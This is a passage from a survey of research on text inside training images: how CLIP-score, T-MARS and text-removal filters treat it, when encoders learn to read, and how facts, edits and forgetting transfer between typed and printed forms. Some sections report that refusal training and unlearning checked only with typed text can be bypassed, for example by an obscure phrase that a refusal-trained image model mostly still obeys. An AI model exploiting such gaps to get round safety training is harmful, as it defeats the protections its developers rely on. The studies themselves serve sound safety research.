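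Pairs connected only by text had a value of −0.89, about the same as pairs with the wrong image (−0.80). Pairs with a relevant picture had similar positive values whether the image had no text (+0.23), unrelated text (+0.24) or matching text (+0.27). The number of training steps was fixed, so each useless pair used training time that could have gone to repeating a useful one. The negative values include this lost time, so they don't prove that the model learned anything harmful.

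Removing the pairs helps whether they waste training steps or teach the model to read, so the distinction hardly matters to someone choosing data under a fixed budget. It does matter for what the model has learned, because a model that has learned to read will keep doing so after training ends, while wasted steps have no lasting effect.

### The trade-off between reading and seeing

ImageNet classification requires little reading, so it shows only the harm from text in training images. To look for benefits, Lin and colleagues pretrained BLIP, a vision-language model that can write captions and answer questions, on different samples of 3 million LAION-2B pairs. They then fine-tuned each version for several tasks. TextVQA and TextCaps require reading text in photographs, while VQAv2 and COCO mostly don't. The captioning scores use CIDEr, which measures agreement with human-written captions.

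| Pretraining images | TextVQA accuracy | TextCaps captioning | VQAv2 accuracy | COCO captioning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 15.4% | 53.7 | 71.1% | 115.6 |
| Without text | 13.7% | 41.5 | 71.2% | 116.2 |
| With text only | 19.1% | 92.1 | 68.9% | 108.9 |
| With text, but no word shared with the caption | 14.0% | 44.6 | 71.1% | 116.3 |

Training on images with text raised the TextCaps score by 38 points over the random sample and lowered the COCO score by about 7. Pretraining on pairs whose CLIP score fell by at least 0.2 when the text in the image was removed gave 21.1% on TextVQA. Raising the cut-off to 0.3 reduced this to 18.4% and the COCO score to 95.3, because too little training on other visual content eventually makes a model worse at reading text as well.

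The bottom row is the most relevant to text that caption filters miss. BLIP learned roughly as little reading from images whose text shared no word with the caption as from images with no text, as expected from the training losses. Such text may still have an effect in a real dataset, which also contains parrot captions, because a model that has learned to read from those captions may also extract words that no caption repeats.

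Image encoders can also learn to read without captions. In *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained encoders on 2 billion images, without text labels, from MetaCLIP, an open reconstruction of CLIP's dataset. Their main method, DINOv2, teaches an encoder to give similar vectors to different views of one image. They used a small vision-language model to select images containing text (50.3% of the total) and a narrower set containing charts, tables or documents (1.3%). Each encoder was trained on 2 billion examples, counting repeats, so training on the narrower set used each image about 77 times.

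The researchers then froze the encoders, connected them to a language model and tuned the combination to answer questions. On OCR and chart tasks, the average score was 26.8 for the encoder trained on all the images, 33.2 for the one trained on images with text, and 40.4 for the one trained on charts and documents. A CLIP encoder of the same size, trained on all the images with their captions, scored 36.1. Training on only charts and documents slightly lowered the score on questions about general image content, from 72.8 to 70.7.

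Lin and colleagues' text-only samples did more damage to visual skills, but the two studies differ in almost every respect, including training method, scale and tests. Fan and colleagues trained the encoder without captions or labels, but they also tuned the language model on data with text answers. The encoder must already have held information about letter shapes and document layout before that tuning.

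### When reading ability appears

The ability to read text in images develops late in ordinary CLIP training. In *Emergence of Text Readability in Vision Language Models*, Park, Chun and colleagues (2025) trained ViT-B/16 models on DataComp-1B and saved 32 checkpoints from each run. They built a test of 3,000 captions, each paired with a matching picture and an image of the caption's text. The model passed an item if, given the image of the text, it ranked the correct plain-text caption above all the others.

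ImageNet accuracy rose steadily from the start, but the reading score stayed near zero until the model had seen about 200 million samples, and then climbed sharply. The climb began at about the same point in runs of 256 million, 640 million and 1.28 billion samples. Park and colleagues also tested 114 public OpenCLIP models with various architectures and training sets. Across all of them, reading appeared at around 40% ImageNet accuracy.

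The improvement may look abrupt partly because of how the test is scored. A correct caption that rises from 2,000th place to second gets no credit, so gradual progress can look like a sudden jump. The late start is harder to explain by the scoring.

The 40% mark describes typical web data and is not a necessary stage. In Lin and colleagues' runs with 3 million pairs, the model trained only on images with text was the best at matching single rendered words, although its ImageNet accuracy was only 7.1%. Matching one word is easier than picking out a whole caption, but the result suggests that a model can learn to read early when its training data contains little else to learn.

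The encoders learned to match rendered text to a picture of what it describes even later. After more than a billion samples, the ViT-B/16 ranked the right picture first only about 10% of the time, while it found the right plain-text caption more than 70% of the time. The larger ViT-L/16 reached about 20% on pictures. The encoders could evidently recognise strings of letters well before they connected them with the things they name. Park and colleagues suggest that the delay arises because contrastive training compares images with captions, never with other images.

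A developer who tests a dataset with a small trial run could wrongly conclude that the text in the images doesn't matter. A CLIP model may appear unable to read after training on 50 million pairs, but a full run on the same data would teach it to read competently.

### T-MARS

If a useful picture stays useful with text on it, a filter should remove only the pairs that have nothing else to offer. Maini and colleagues designed T-MARS (Text Masking and Re-Scoring) to do this:

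1. A text detector called FAST marks the regions of the image that contain text, without reading them.
2. The software fills each region with the average colour of the surrounding pixels.
3. A pretrained CLIP model scores the masked image against the original caption.
4. The filter keeps the half of the pairs with the highest masked scores.

The masked copies serve only for scoring. Training uses the original images, with their text intact.

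When the title is removed from a book cover with a plain background, nothing left in the image matches the caption, so its score drops sharply. A photograph of a wine bottle labelled "vintage" still looks like a wine bottle without the text and can pass the filter. Detecting text also takes roughly a tenth of the computation needed to read it.

Maini and colleagues compared T-MARS with other filters, including the text-matching filter described earlier, on a pool of 64 million LAION pairs. Every model had the same training budget, so a model with half the data was trained on each pair twice.

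| Filter | Share of pool kept | ImageNet accuracy | Retrieval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further filtering | 100% | 26.3% | 23.9% |
| Highest CLIP scores | 50% | 25.7% | 23.4% |
| Text matching | 86.4% | 29.1% | 25.8% |
| T-MARS | 50% | 32.5% | 25.0% |

With a ResNet-50 encoder, T-MARS added 6.1 points on ImageNet, while an equally strict cut by ordinary CLIP score did slightly worse than no cut. The gain therefore came from the masking, and not just from the smaller dataset. Text matching did better on retrieval, which tests whether a model can match images with captions. In a DataComp pool of 128 million pairs, T-MARS reached 33.0% on ImageNet, against 27.3% for the benchmark's CLIP-score filter and 17.6% for unfiltered data. T-MARS used a masked-score cut-off of 0.281 on this pool and kept about a fifth of it.

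In the hand-sorted LAION sample, T-MARS removed 95 of the 103 pairs whose captions matched only the text in the image. It kept 46 of the 96 pairs whose captions matched both the picture and the text, and 71% of the 49 pairs whose text was unrelated to the caption. By those figures, the share of pairs with text in the image fell from 50% to about 36%, but the share with unrelated text rose from 10% to about 14%. Covering irrelevant text doesn't lower the score, so T-MARS doesn't filter out pairs for containing it. Pairs with unrelated text are harder to audit than the others because their captions don't reveal the text in the image.

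*The Devil is in the Details* (2023) proposes mirroring each image before CLIP scores it, to keep CLIP from reading the text. OpenAI's CLIP models were never trained on mirrored images, so they largely fail to read reversed letters but still recognize mirrored objects such as dogs. Mirroring takes less compute than running a text detector, and it also leaves the text in the training images.

The gains from strict filtering shrink as training gets longer. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024), a follow-up from the group behind T-MARS, reports runs on a 128-million-pair DataComp pool with training budgets from 32 million to 640 million samples. At 128 million samples, a LAION-style filter that kept about 10% of the pool scored 7.5 points higher than no filtering, averaged over 18 tasks. Beyond 450 million samples it fell behind, because the model had seen every remaining pair more than 30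 times. Similarly, with T-MARS, looser cut-offs overtook keeping the top 20% at larger budgets. A developer with a lot of compute and a limited pool therefore has a reason to keep some of the images with text that a strict filter would remove.

### Removing every image with text

The simplest filter drops any image in which software finds text. Lin and colleagues used this filter to build a subset of LAION-2B and trained a CLIP model on it from scratch. The model averaged 0.163 on rendered single words, about half the score of OpenAI's CLIP. Its ImageNet accuracy was 52.6%, compared with 63.3% for OpenAI's model and 66.6% for the OpenCLIP model trained on LAION-2B.

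Those accuracy figures are weak evidence of the effect of removing text, because the subset had only 107 million pairs, compared with the 400 million OpenAI used and about 2 billion in LAION-2B. Lin and colleagues also removed near-duplicates and required a CLIP score above 0.3 and an aesthetics score above 0.45. Text detection alone would have left about 900 million images. The other filters reduced that to 107 million, and they could also have raised or lowered accuracy.

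*Less is More* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues at Apple, 2023) controlled for dataset size. The team started with 1.1 billion image-text pairs from internal and public sources and used a text detector, CRAFT, to find text in about 40% of the images. Removing these left 0.7 billion pairs. They then drew a random sample of 0.7 billion pairs from the full set and trained the same model on each of the two smaller sets for the same number of steps. ImageNet accuracy was 70.8% with the text-free set and 68.2% with the random sample. Training on all 1.1 billion pairs gave 68.7%. The text-free model also did about a point better at retrieval on COCO.

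In a fourth run, Cao and colleagues kept all 1.1 billion pairs but blurred the text until people couldn't read it. Accuracy was 68.3%, slightly below the result with readable text. It should have risen if the main problem were that models learn to read instead of learning to see. A book cover with blurred text gives the model no readable title or useful picture, but it still takes up training time. The result fits the view that the main problem is training time wasted on pairs with little visual content, although heavy blurring may also have spoiled some useful pictures.

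Nobody seems to have compared T-MARS with complete text removal on the same pool. Maini and colleagues argue that complete removal discards good images, and their controlled experiment supports this, but their large comparisons tested T-MARS against text matching instead. The gains of 2.6 points reported by Cao and colleagues and 6.1 points reported by Maini and colleagues can't be compared directly, because they come from different datasets and the first model processed about 11 billion samples during training while the second processed 64 million.

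Cao and colleagues accepted that their model might lose the ability to read, since they regarded OCR as a task for a separate module. Training on text-free images also makes models harder to fool with misleading writing, which was one of their aims. Leaving OCR to another module made sense for an encoder that would classify photographs. It suits current vision-language models less well, because users expect them to read documents, screens and signs.

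### Filters in recent datasets

The data these researchers studied is still in use. According to *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), most open replications of CLIP rely on web datasets, and the LAION family is the most common choice. CLIP-score cut-offs are also still used. *Yuan-TecSwin* (2025) describes an image generator whose developers dropped pairs that scored below 0.20 with a multilingual CLIP model. They also removed images resembling known examples of illegal or meaningless content, such as QR codes and barcodes.

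Lin and colleagues found from the LAION-2B clusters that posters, book covers and slides can get very high CLIP scores. This doesn't match a common account of CLIP filtering. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), for example, says the filter helps remove mismatched captions and non-photographic content.

T-MARS remains well known, but there is little evidence of its use in recent training data. *What Does the Caption Really Say?* (2026) lists it among the established filters. *ReSpec* (2025) rejects it for streams of video, where masking would require too much computation. *Filter Like You Test* (2025) combines many existing scores into one filter for DataComp. Its listed inputs include ordinary CLIP scores, a score that imitates the training loss, and the output of classifiers for data quality, but no score based on masked text.

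The carmaker Xpeng trained *TuringViT* (2026) partly on images from DataComp-1B and LAION-2B. The team discarded images with very low resolution, severe blur, little texture or odd proportions. Several models then wrote new captions for each remaining image, and a scoring formula picked the best. The formula gives higher scores to captions that fit their own image better than other images, and to captions with more varied wording. The team describes no step that detects or masks text. Printed words tend to be distinctive, so captions that quote them might score well if the captioning models copy text and the scoring model can recognize it.

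*Clipstral* (2026), from Mistral, describes a training set of about 7.6 billion image-text pairs. It mentions removing duplicates but no filter for text in images. The model processed about 150,000 pairs per step for 370,000 steps, or roughly 55 billion pairs. If it learned to read after 200 million samples, as in Park and colleagues' runs, it would have done so within the first 0.4% of training, though the timing could differ because Clipstral's architecture and data are different. The 2023 results from models that saw tens of millions of pairs can't reliably predict how much text in images harms or helps a model at this scale.

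Other developers have started to seek out images that contain text. The *Ovis-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes an image generator whose pretraining data deliberately includes posters, banners, logos and screen layouts, along with synthetic images of cleanly rendered text. Wei and colleagues likewise collected LAION images that contain text for DeepSeek-OCR.

The filter used in *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* falls between these approaches. It sorted images into ten groups by the text-area score described earlier and kept only the lowest group and the top four. In practice this was close to a removal filter, because it discarded 3.27 million images with middling scores and kept only 4,017 with large, clear text. The lowest group, with nearly 36 million images, can still contain small print.

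All of these filters are meant to improve a model's image recognition, text recognition or image generation. Their rules differ, but none depends on what the text means.

| Filter | What happens to text in the image | Reason for dropping a pair |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP score | The image encoder may read some of it | Low similarity with the caption |
| Text matching | OCR reads it | Text and caption share five consecutive characters |
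| T-MARS | A detector finds it and the software covers it | Low similarity once the text is covered |
| Mirrored CLIP score | Mirroring makes it hard for CLIP to read | Low similarity with the mirrored image |
| Complete removal | A detector or OCR finds it | The image contains text |
| Re-LAION-Caption 19M | A detector measures its area | Text covers a middling share of the image |

If someone replaced the sponsor's slogan on the robotics flyer with a private phone number or a racial slur in the same type and position, T-MARS would cover the same rectangle and compute the same score. Complete removal would drop both versions, and the area measure would treat them alike. An ordinary CLIP score might shift slightly, though not by design. Text matching comes closest to inspecting the text because it transcribes every image, but it uses the transcript only to look for five characters in common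 with the caption.

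## Training language models on rendered text and on plain text

Experiments on image encoders compare training sets with more or less text in their images, but they don't show whether a language model learns the same thing from a sentence in an image as from the same sentence in plain text. If it does, an auditor who skips a flyer misses as much as one who skips a paragraph. If it doesn't, some of the text in scraped images may have no effect on the model, and some may have effects that typed questions don't reveal.

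A fair comparison of training on rendered text and on plain text needs the same words in both versions, shown equally often, with no figures or layout that only one version preserves. Researchers should test each trained model with both typed and rendered questions, because a model may be able to use a fact only when the question is in the format it learned the fact from. The words should also have the same role in training. Under the usual next-token loss, a model is trained to predict plain text but not words in an image, so replacing one with the other changes both the input format and whether the model is trained to predict the words.

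No published experiment seems to meet all four conditions, but several meet two or three.

### Page images and parsed text

The largest comparison is in *Scalable Visual Pretraining for Language Intelligence*, which continued training four existing models on a collection of scientific PDFs. One version used plain text that the parser MinerU2.5 extracted from each page, and the other used an image of the page. Both versions started from the same checkpoint, included the same additional text and ended with the same fine-tuning.

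In the Qwen runs, the PDFs came to about 80 billion tokens as text and 20 billion as images. The paper's claim that visual pretraining needs 25% of the token budget refers to the PDFs alone. With the other text included, the totals were 180 billion tokens with the PDFs as text and 120 billion with the PDFs as images.

The researchers then tested the models on plain-text questions from four benchmarks: MMLU-Pro (exam questions in many subjects), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science), AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) and HLE (very hard expert questions). Each cell gives the score after training on parsed text, then the score after training on page images.

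| Starting model | MMLU-Pro | GPQA Diamond | AIME 2025 | HLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 (multimodal) | 83.9 / 85.1 | 76.2 / 79.3 | 89.6 / 90.2 | 15.7 / 16.7 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision (multimodal) | 50.6 / 51.5 | 30.2 / 33.1 | 13.8 / 18.5 | 6.1 / 7.0 |
| Qwen 3 (language only) | 81.5 / 81.9 | 74.9 / 77.1 | 75.0 / 77.0 | 11.4 / 11.8 |
| Llama 3.1 (language only) | 60.6 / 62.8 | 43.9 / 47.1 | 23.7 / 24.3 | 6.8 / 7.2 |

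Models trained on page images scored higher in all 16 comparisons, though some margins were small. An appendix table that seems to describe the same Qwen 3 runs lists the page-image score on GPQA as 75.95 instead of 77.08, which would halve the gain on that benchmark. Even so, training on page images evidently improved answers to typed questions.

The page images and the parsed text had different content, because parsing a scientific page loses its diagrams and can garble its equations and tables. The comparison therefore doesn't show that models learn more from printed words than from typed ones. When the researchers sorted their evaluation material by how much visual structure it contained, the advantage of page images grew with the density of figures, equations and tables. The two methods did about equally well on text-dominant pages, which were the closest to a fair test of words against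 words. That tie could mean that models learned as much from printed prose as from parsed prose, or that the PDFs' prose added little in either form.

The training objectives also differed. For page images, a frozen vision encoder turns each patch into a vector $u$, the software discards blank patches, and the language model produces a prediction $\hat u$ of the next vector. The loss is

$$L_{\text{visual}}=-\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{i\in B}\log\frac{e^{\cos(\hat u_{i+1},\,u_{i+1})/\tau}}{\sum_{j\in B}e^{\cos(\hat u_{i+1},\,u_{j+1})/\tau}}$$

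where $B$ is the batch of patches and $\tau$ is 0.07. The model has to pick out the true next patch from the others in the batch, much as CLIP picks out the right caption. The printed page is therefore a target in its own right, unlike a flyer under the ordinary loss. In the main Qwen 3.5 runs, the researchers added this visual loss to the text loss with a weight of 0.1.

Training on pages this way also brought the model's internal vectors for images and text closer together. For 100 held-out pages, the average cosine similarity between a page image and its parsed text rose from 0.63 to 0.91, although no training example paired the two. This could help the model use what it learned from one form when processing the other. The researchers say their method still depends on ordinary text pretraining and that they haven't tested it on natural images.

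### The same description, typed or printed

*Text-Printed Image* (Yamabe, Waseda and colleagues, 2025) kept the loss fixed and changed only whether the text was typed or printed in an image. A vision-language model wrote a description of each training image. The team then fine-tuned four other models to answer questions using either the typed description or the same description printed in black on a white square 336 pixels wide. In both cases, the description was context and the answer was the target. A further run used the original images as an upper limit.

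| Model | Before fine-tuning | Typed descriptions | Printed descriptions | Original images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 39.9 | 47.1 | 50.0 | 55.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 43.6 | 50.7 | 52.2 | 57.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 69.8 | 77.1 | 77.9 | 80.0 |
| Llama 3.2 11B Vision | 45.6 | 58.5 | 72.3 | 74.4 |

These scores are averages over seven benchmarks. Every model scored higher after training on printed text, but the gain ranged from less than a point for Qwen to almost 14 points for Llama. On ChartQA, a set of questions about charts, Llama scored 46.7% after training on typed text and 73.3% after training on printed text.

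Every benchmark question came with a real picture, and a fair test would also include questions without one. The benchmarks also tested skill at answering questions about new photographs and charts more than recall of training content. Training on printed descriptions gave the models practice in using the vision encoder's output. Yamabe and colleagues explain the gap similarly. They say that image features and text features occupy different regions of a model's internal space, so training on one only partly prepares the model for the other.

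Skills learned from images can also fail to transfer to text. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) compared instruction-tuned Qwen-2.5 and Mistral models with versions that also had vision training. The vision-trained models did well on a geometry task when given the figure as an image, but they did no better than the models without vision training when given the lines as coordinates in plain text.

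### Edits made in plain text

The clearest evidence of a barrier between typed and printed words comes from Kulshreshtha, Kaswan and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal View Training*. They worked mainly with Qwen3-Omni, which accepts text, speech and images. Their method presents each training question in three forms: typed, spoken by a synthetic voice, and printed on a white canvas. The answer is always plain text. If $L_m$ is the loss on the answer for form $m$, the combined loss is

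$$L=\tau\log\left(\frac{1}{3}\sum_{m}e^{L_m/\tau}\right)$$

This is the plain average when $\tau$ is very large, but the form with the highest loss dominates as $\tau$ gets small. If the losses are 0.5 for typed, 1.0 for spoken and 1.5 for printed questions, the printed version gets about half of the weight at $\tau=1$ and over 99% at $\tau=0.1$. The adaptive version of the method lowers $\tau$ from 1 to 0.1 during training.

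The team applied the method to three tasks. In the first, the model learned 4,000 question-answer pairs about invented authors. In the second, it had to forget 200 of those pairs. In the third, it learned 1,000 edits to facts, such as changing a character's location from Mars to the Moon.

The team also ran four baselines that used only typed questions. One was ordinary training, one added paraphrases, and two added noise to the model's inputs. The table gives each baseline's average score with and without the adaptive three-form method.

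| Test | Typed training, typed question | Typed training, printed question | Three-form training, typed question | Three-form training, printed question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited fact, original question | 96.1% | 7.4% | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| Edited fact, reworded question | 69.8% | 6.4% | 90.5% | 65.5% |
| Unrelated fact | 17.5% | 6.1% | 15.9% | 7.7% |
| Invented authors, reworded question | 45.8% | 32.4% | 60.3% | 57.2% |
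| Forgetting | 18.4% | 2.4% | 45.3% | 11.4% |

The first four rows measure how much of the reference answer's wording the model reproduces. The last row is a p-value, and a higher value means the model is harder to distinguish from one that was never trained on the forgotten authors.

Edits held about 96% of the time when questions were typed, 37.5% when they were spoken, and only 7.4% when they were shown as images. *Reading, Not Thinking* (2026) documents that models often do worse in general on questions shown as images. This probably explains some of the drop from typed questions to images, but not all of it, because scores on unrelated facts fell by about two thirds while scores on the edited facts fell by more than nine tenths.

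Scores on the invented authors fell much less. The reference answers in that task tend to be longer phrases, so a model can get partial credit for common words without having learned the fact. The edits are the cleaner test because their answers are short.

Three-form training closed the gap on the original questions, but by then the model had been trained on those questions in print. A 25-point gap remained on the reworded questions, which the model had not been trained on in any form.

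None of the training conditions used printed questions alone. The experiments therefore measure how well training on typed questions carries over to printed ones, but not the reverse, which is what matters for text in scraped images. They also can't separate the effect of print from that of speech.

### The content-and-surface account

Kulshreshtha and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation for why several forms help. Consider the direction in which the model's weights would have to move to make the right answer more likely. For a question in form $m$, they split this direction into two parts:

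$$u_m=a+e_m$$

The content part $a$ comes from the fact and is the same in every form, while the surface part $e_m$ comes from the wording, typeface or voice. Training on the typed question alone moves the weights along $a+e_T$, so some of the change depends on surface details that another version of the question won't share.

Let $\rho$ be the share of the typed surface part that survives rewording. The fraction of the training gain that carries over to a reworded typed question is then

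$$\nu=1-\frac{1-\rho}{1+\Pi}$$

where $\Pi$ depends on the surface parts of the forms used in training. Adding a form can't reduce it. If the surface parts are at right angles to one another and each is as long as the content part, $\Pi$ equals the number of forms. With $\rho=0.4$, training on one form carries over 70% of the gain, and training on three carries over 85%. These are made-up values, but they convey the idea. A change that has to work for a typed, a spoken and a printed question can rely less on the quirks of any one of them.

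The same algebra applies when a model trained on typed questions is given a printed one. If the surface parts of the two forms have nothing in common, the fraction that carries over is $1/(1+\lVert e_T\rVert^2)$, or half in this example. For a model trained on printed questions and given a typed one, the fraction would be $1/(1+\lVert e_I\rVert^2)$, where $e_I$ is the surface part of the printed form. Transfer would then be weaker from the form with the larger surface part. An image-only training run would test this.

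In the editing task, the team compared the weight change needed for each form of a question with the change needed for a reworded typed question about the same fact. The average cosine similarity was 0.71 for typed questions, 0.46 for spoken ones and 0.35 for printed ones, and about zero when the facts differed. The model had already trained on all three forms, so these figures may overstate the overlap in a model trained only on typed questions. Partial overlap is compatible with an edit score of 7.4%, because an edit can make the new answer to a printed question more likely while another answer remains the most likely.

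Compared with ordinary typed training, the adaptive version of the method raised recall on the invented authors from 42.3% to 57.5%, and raised the score for edited facts on reworded questions from 61.8% to 87.0%. Adding one typed paraphrase of each question did nearly as well, at 54.6% and 86.7%, so variety may matter more than the use of images or sound. The team also trained each method until it stopped improving, so exposure to the training data wasn't matched. The forgetting score rose from 13.8% to 54.5%, with a standard deviation of 20 points across three runs, and the team warns that small shifts can change this measure a lot.

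Training on printed questions can also help a model that will later handle only text. The team temporarily attached speech and image encoders to four text-only language models, trained them in the same way and then removed the encoders. Recall on typed questions rose by an average of 17.8 points. The training also included the typed questions, so the gain doesn't show that the models would have learned the facts from print and speech alone.

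### Facts learned from pictures

In *Quantifying Cross-Modality Memorization in Vision-Language Models*, Wen, Huang and colleagues (2025) invented 100 people and produced 100 portraits and 100 written descriptions of each. They fine-tuned the open model Gemma-3-4B to name each person from only the portraits or only the descriptions, then tested it on both. Because the images were portraits, the study doesn't compare rendered text with plain text.

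Knowledge transferred only partly between descriptions and portraits, and more of it transferred from portraits to descriptions than the reverse. In runs that also taught each person's favourite number, models trained on descriptions named the person correctly from every new description but from only about 35% of new portraits, while those trained on portraits did so from every new portrait and from 62% to 68% of descriptions. Larger models, with 12 and 27 billion parameters, were more accurate on both, but the share of knowledge that transferred hardly changed.

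Captioned portraits of other invented people improved the transfer, but captioned photographs from COCO, a general dataset, did not. A model trained on billions of ordinary image-caption pairs may therefore still fail to connect what it learns from a specialised kind of image with the text it can generate.

Removing knowledge also worked unevenly across forms. To make a model forget people's names, Wen and colleagues retrained it with a different name for each person. When the model had learned the names from portraits and was retrained on descriptions, it largely stopped giving the original names for descriptions but still gave them for portraits. Retraining in the same form the model had learned from worked about equally well for both. This result and the low forgetting scores for printed questions in the three-form experiments are reasons to doubt any removal that developers have checked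 only with typed questions.

Transfer is even weaker when a model learns a fact by generating images of it. In *Can Visual Generation Expand What Unified Multimodal Models Know?*, Li, Hong and colleagues (2026) trained three models that produce both images and text. The prompts named invented things, and only the target images contained the facts about them. For example, a prompt might ask for a picture of Arvenbrock's jersey, and only the target image would show the number 10. The dataset had 350 such facts in seven categories, with about 25 images for each fact.

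Two of the categories, book titles and jersey numbers, consisted of printed characters. The table compares how often the models drew the right answer with how often they gave it in reply to a typed question.

| Model | Titles drawn | Titles answered | Numbers drawn | Numbers answered | All seven categories drawn | All seven answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAGEL | 36% | 0% | 4% | 0% | 31.4% | 8.9% |
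| GLM-Omni | 16% | 0% | 72% | 2% | 54.0% | 14.6% |
| SenseNova-U1 | 78% | 0% | 88% | 0% | 61.1% | 20.0% |

Guessing would score about 16% across the seven categories. Only SenseNova-U1 scored higher, partly because it got 68% on questions about which of two countries was larger, where guessing would get 50%. The paper describes this as direct but incomplete transfer. There was almost no transfer for printed words and numbers.

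The scoring exaggerates the gap for titles a little. A drawn title could have up to three wrong characters, depending on its length, and still count as correct, while a typed answer had to match exactly apart from capitals and punctuation. This difference can't easily explain why a model drew 39 of 50 titles acceptably but answered none correctly in text.

Li and colleagues then trained the models on typed answers for half of the things in each category and tested them on the other half. Scores improved for some shapes and sizes but stayed at zero for titles and numbers. Typed answers about titles and numbers still scored zero after training on answers that included a generated picture. When the models could draw a picture before answering, scores on numbers rose to 4%, 36% and 20%, but scores on titles remained at zero. By analogy, an image generator could learn to draw the robotics flyer,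 including its slogan, without being able to quote the slogan.

*Modal Aphasia* (Aerni, Swanson and colleagues, 2025) found the same split with other material. ChatGPT-5 got about 6% of the details wrong when it drew famous film posters from memory, and 45% when it described them. In controlled experiments, two open models learned to draw 600 invented faces but could describe them only slightly better than chance. Training updated only the language model at the core of each system, so what they learned about the faces wasn't stored in a separate image component that they couldn't use when answering in text.

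### Printed numbers beside a face

In all of these experiments, the model needed the words or pictures to perform its task, but it doesn't need most of the text in scraped images. A smaller experiment by Wen and colleagues is closest to this ordinary case. They overlaid each invented person's favourite number on the training portraits, but the only training target was still the person's name.

To test whether training on the numbers had affected the model, the researchers overlaid a test portrait with either the person's own number or someone else's and compared the model's loss on the name. After 100 passes through the data, the loss distinguished the two cases with an AUC of about 70%, meaning that a randomly chosen portrait with the right number had about a 70% chance of getting a lower loss than one with a wrong number. Guessing would give 50%. When the researchers asked the model for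 the numbers directly, it almost never gave them.

Each person had their own number, so reading it would help the model predict the name. They are therefore not quite right to describe the number as irrelevant to the task. The result looks like a weaker form of the shortcut that Bleeker and colleagues created with digits on photographs. A sponsor's slogan that appears on one flyer predicts little about the flyer's caption and should have a weaker effect on the model.

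Still, the experiment is direct evidence that printed characters can affect a model even when they are never targets. It also shows why a test should measure the model's probabilities as well as its answers. No version of the experiment presented the number as plain text, so it can't show whether the effect was weaker because the number appeared as pixels.

### Habits and values

Far less is known about habits, such as refusing certain requests or favouring a point of view. No published experiment seems to have tested whether a habit or value that a model learns from rendered text also appears in typed conversations.

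The closest test is a case study by Aerni and colleagues. They taught Janus-Pro, an open model that can generate images, to produce pictures of feet in response to the obscure phrase "secondary balance units". They then trained it, using only text, to refuse requests for pictures of feet. It refused 89% of requests that used the ordinary word, but only 24% of those that used the obscure phrase. The rates varied considerably between the three training runs, but in every run the model refused less often when the request used the obscure phrase.

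The model had learned to refuse mostly based on particular words rather than on what it would draw. This is a reason for caution about safety training done in only one form. It provides little evidence about transfer in the reverse direction, from text in images to typed behaviour, because both kinds of request were typed and the training images were pictures of feet.

In an older study, *Text as Images*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2023) moved the instructions in eight benchmarks from plain text into the picture, and open models became much worse at following them. The team then trained a model on both forms, and it could follow either. Here too, a behaviour learned mainly from typed text carried over only partly to images until training included rendered text.

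### The missing experiment

Nobody has compared training a model on incidental text planted as pixels in ordinary web images with training it on the same text planted as plain text. An open vision-language model and a public dataset of web pages would be enough for this comparison.

The slogan on the robotics flyer might state that an invented company, Orrel Pumps, was founded in a certain town. The researchers would prepare five versions of the page.

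| Version | Where the sentence appears | Is the sentence a target? |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | Printed in the image | No |
| Pixels with transcript | Printed in the image and repeated in the text after it | Yes |
| Plain text | In the paragraph beside the image | Yes |
| Plain text without loss | In the same paragraph, but training skips the loss on its tokens | No |
| Control | Nowhere | No |

In the last three versions, the flyer would carry a neutral sentence of the same length in the same typeface, so that every image is equally crowded. Comparing the first version with the third would show whether an unread image matters as much as an unread paragraph. Comparing the first with the fourth would isolate the effect of pixels, since the sentence is only context in both. Any difference between the third and the fourth would come from the loss.

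Some facts are easier to learn than others. To cancel out those differences, the researchers could do five training runs and rotate the facts so that each one appears once in every version. They should also vary the number of exposures, perhaps 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, and use a different image, typeface and size each time. With 400 facts for each combination of version and exposure count, a run would need about 2.2 million altered pages, less than 2% of OBELICS.

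An exposure counts only if the model could have read the sentence. The planted text must stay legible after resizing and cropping, which the researchers could check by asking the partly trained model to transcribe a sample. They should also begin planting only after the model has learned to read, which happened late in the CLIP runs by Park and colleagues. Otherwise, a null result might only mean that the model saw the sentences before it could read them. The researchers should also search captions and nearby paragraphs for the invented names, since a single accidental repetition would turn a printed word into a training target.

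Afterwards, the researchers would ask about every fact in both typed and printed questions. For each kind of question $q$, they could report

$$R_q=\frac{P_q-C_q}{X_q-C_q}$$

where $P_q$, $X_q$ and $C_q$ are the scores for the pixel, plain-text and control versions. A value of 1 would mean that pixels taught as much as plain text, and 0 that they taught nothing. The ratio is useful only where plain text clearly beats the control. With 400 facts, a rise from 1% correct in the control to 5% in the pixel version would be more than three standard errors. The researchers should also record the probability of the right answer against plausible wrong ones, because the favourite-number experiment found a trace there and almost nothing in the model's replies.

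Researchers need separate training runs to study habits, because a habit learned from one version of the text can spread to all of a model's answers. One run could include thousands of screenshots of helpdesk chats in which the agent always suggests repairing a product before replacing it. Another would include the same chats as plain text, and a third would include screenshots of chats without the habit. Researchers would then test whether each model favors repair when a user asks for advice on another subject, both in typed text and in an image. Testing before and after the usual instruction tuning would show whether that stage removes the habit.

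The existing evidence suggests that the pixel version would give results similar to plain text with no loss computed on it, and that both would be near the control on direct questions. That would fit the BLIP runs by Lin and colleagues, in which text in images added almost nothing to the model's ability to read when the captions didn't repeat it. Many repetitions might still leave a detectable difference in probabilities. The effect of chat screenshots is harder to predict, because a long conversation in an image can help a model predict the surrounding text in many small ways.

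Image generators would need separate runs, because they learn to draw the printed letters. Those runs would test whether any of the slogan carries over into their typed answers.

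## How trained models use text they read from an image

The training experiments changed the data a model learned from, but a larger group of studies changes only the input to a trained model. Researchers give the model the same words as plain text and as text in an image, then compare its answers. This can show that the model processes the two forms differently, but it is only indirect evidence about learning, because a model can use a sentence in its input without storing any of it in its weights.

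### The modality gap

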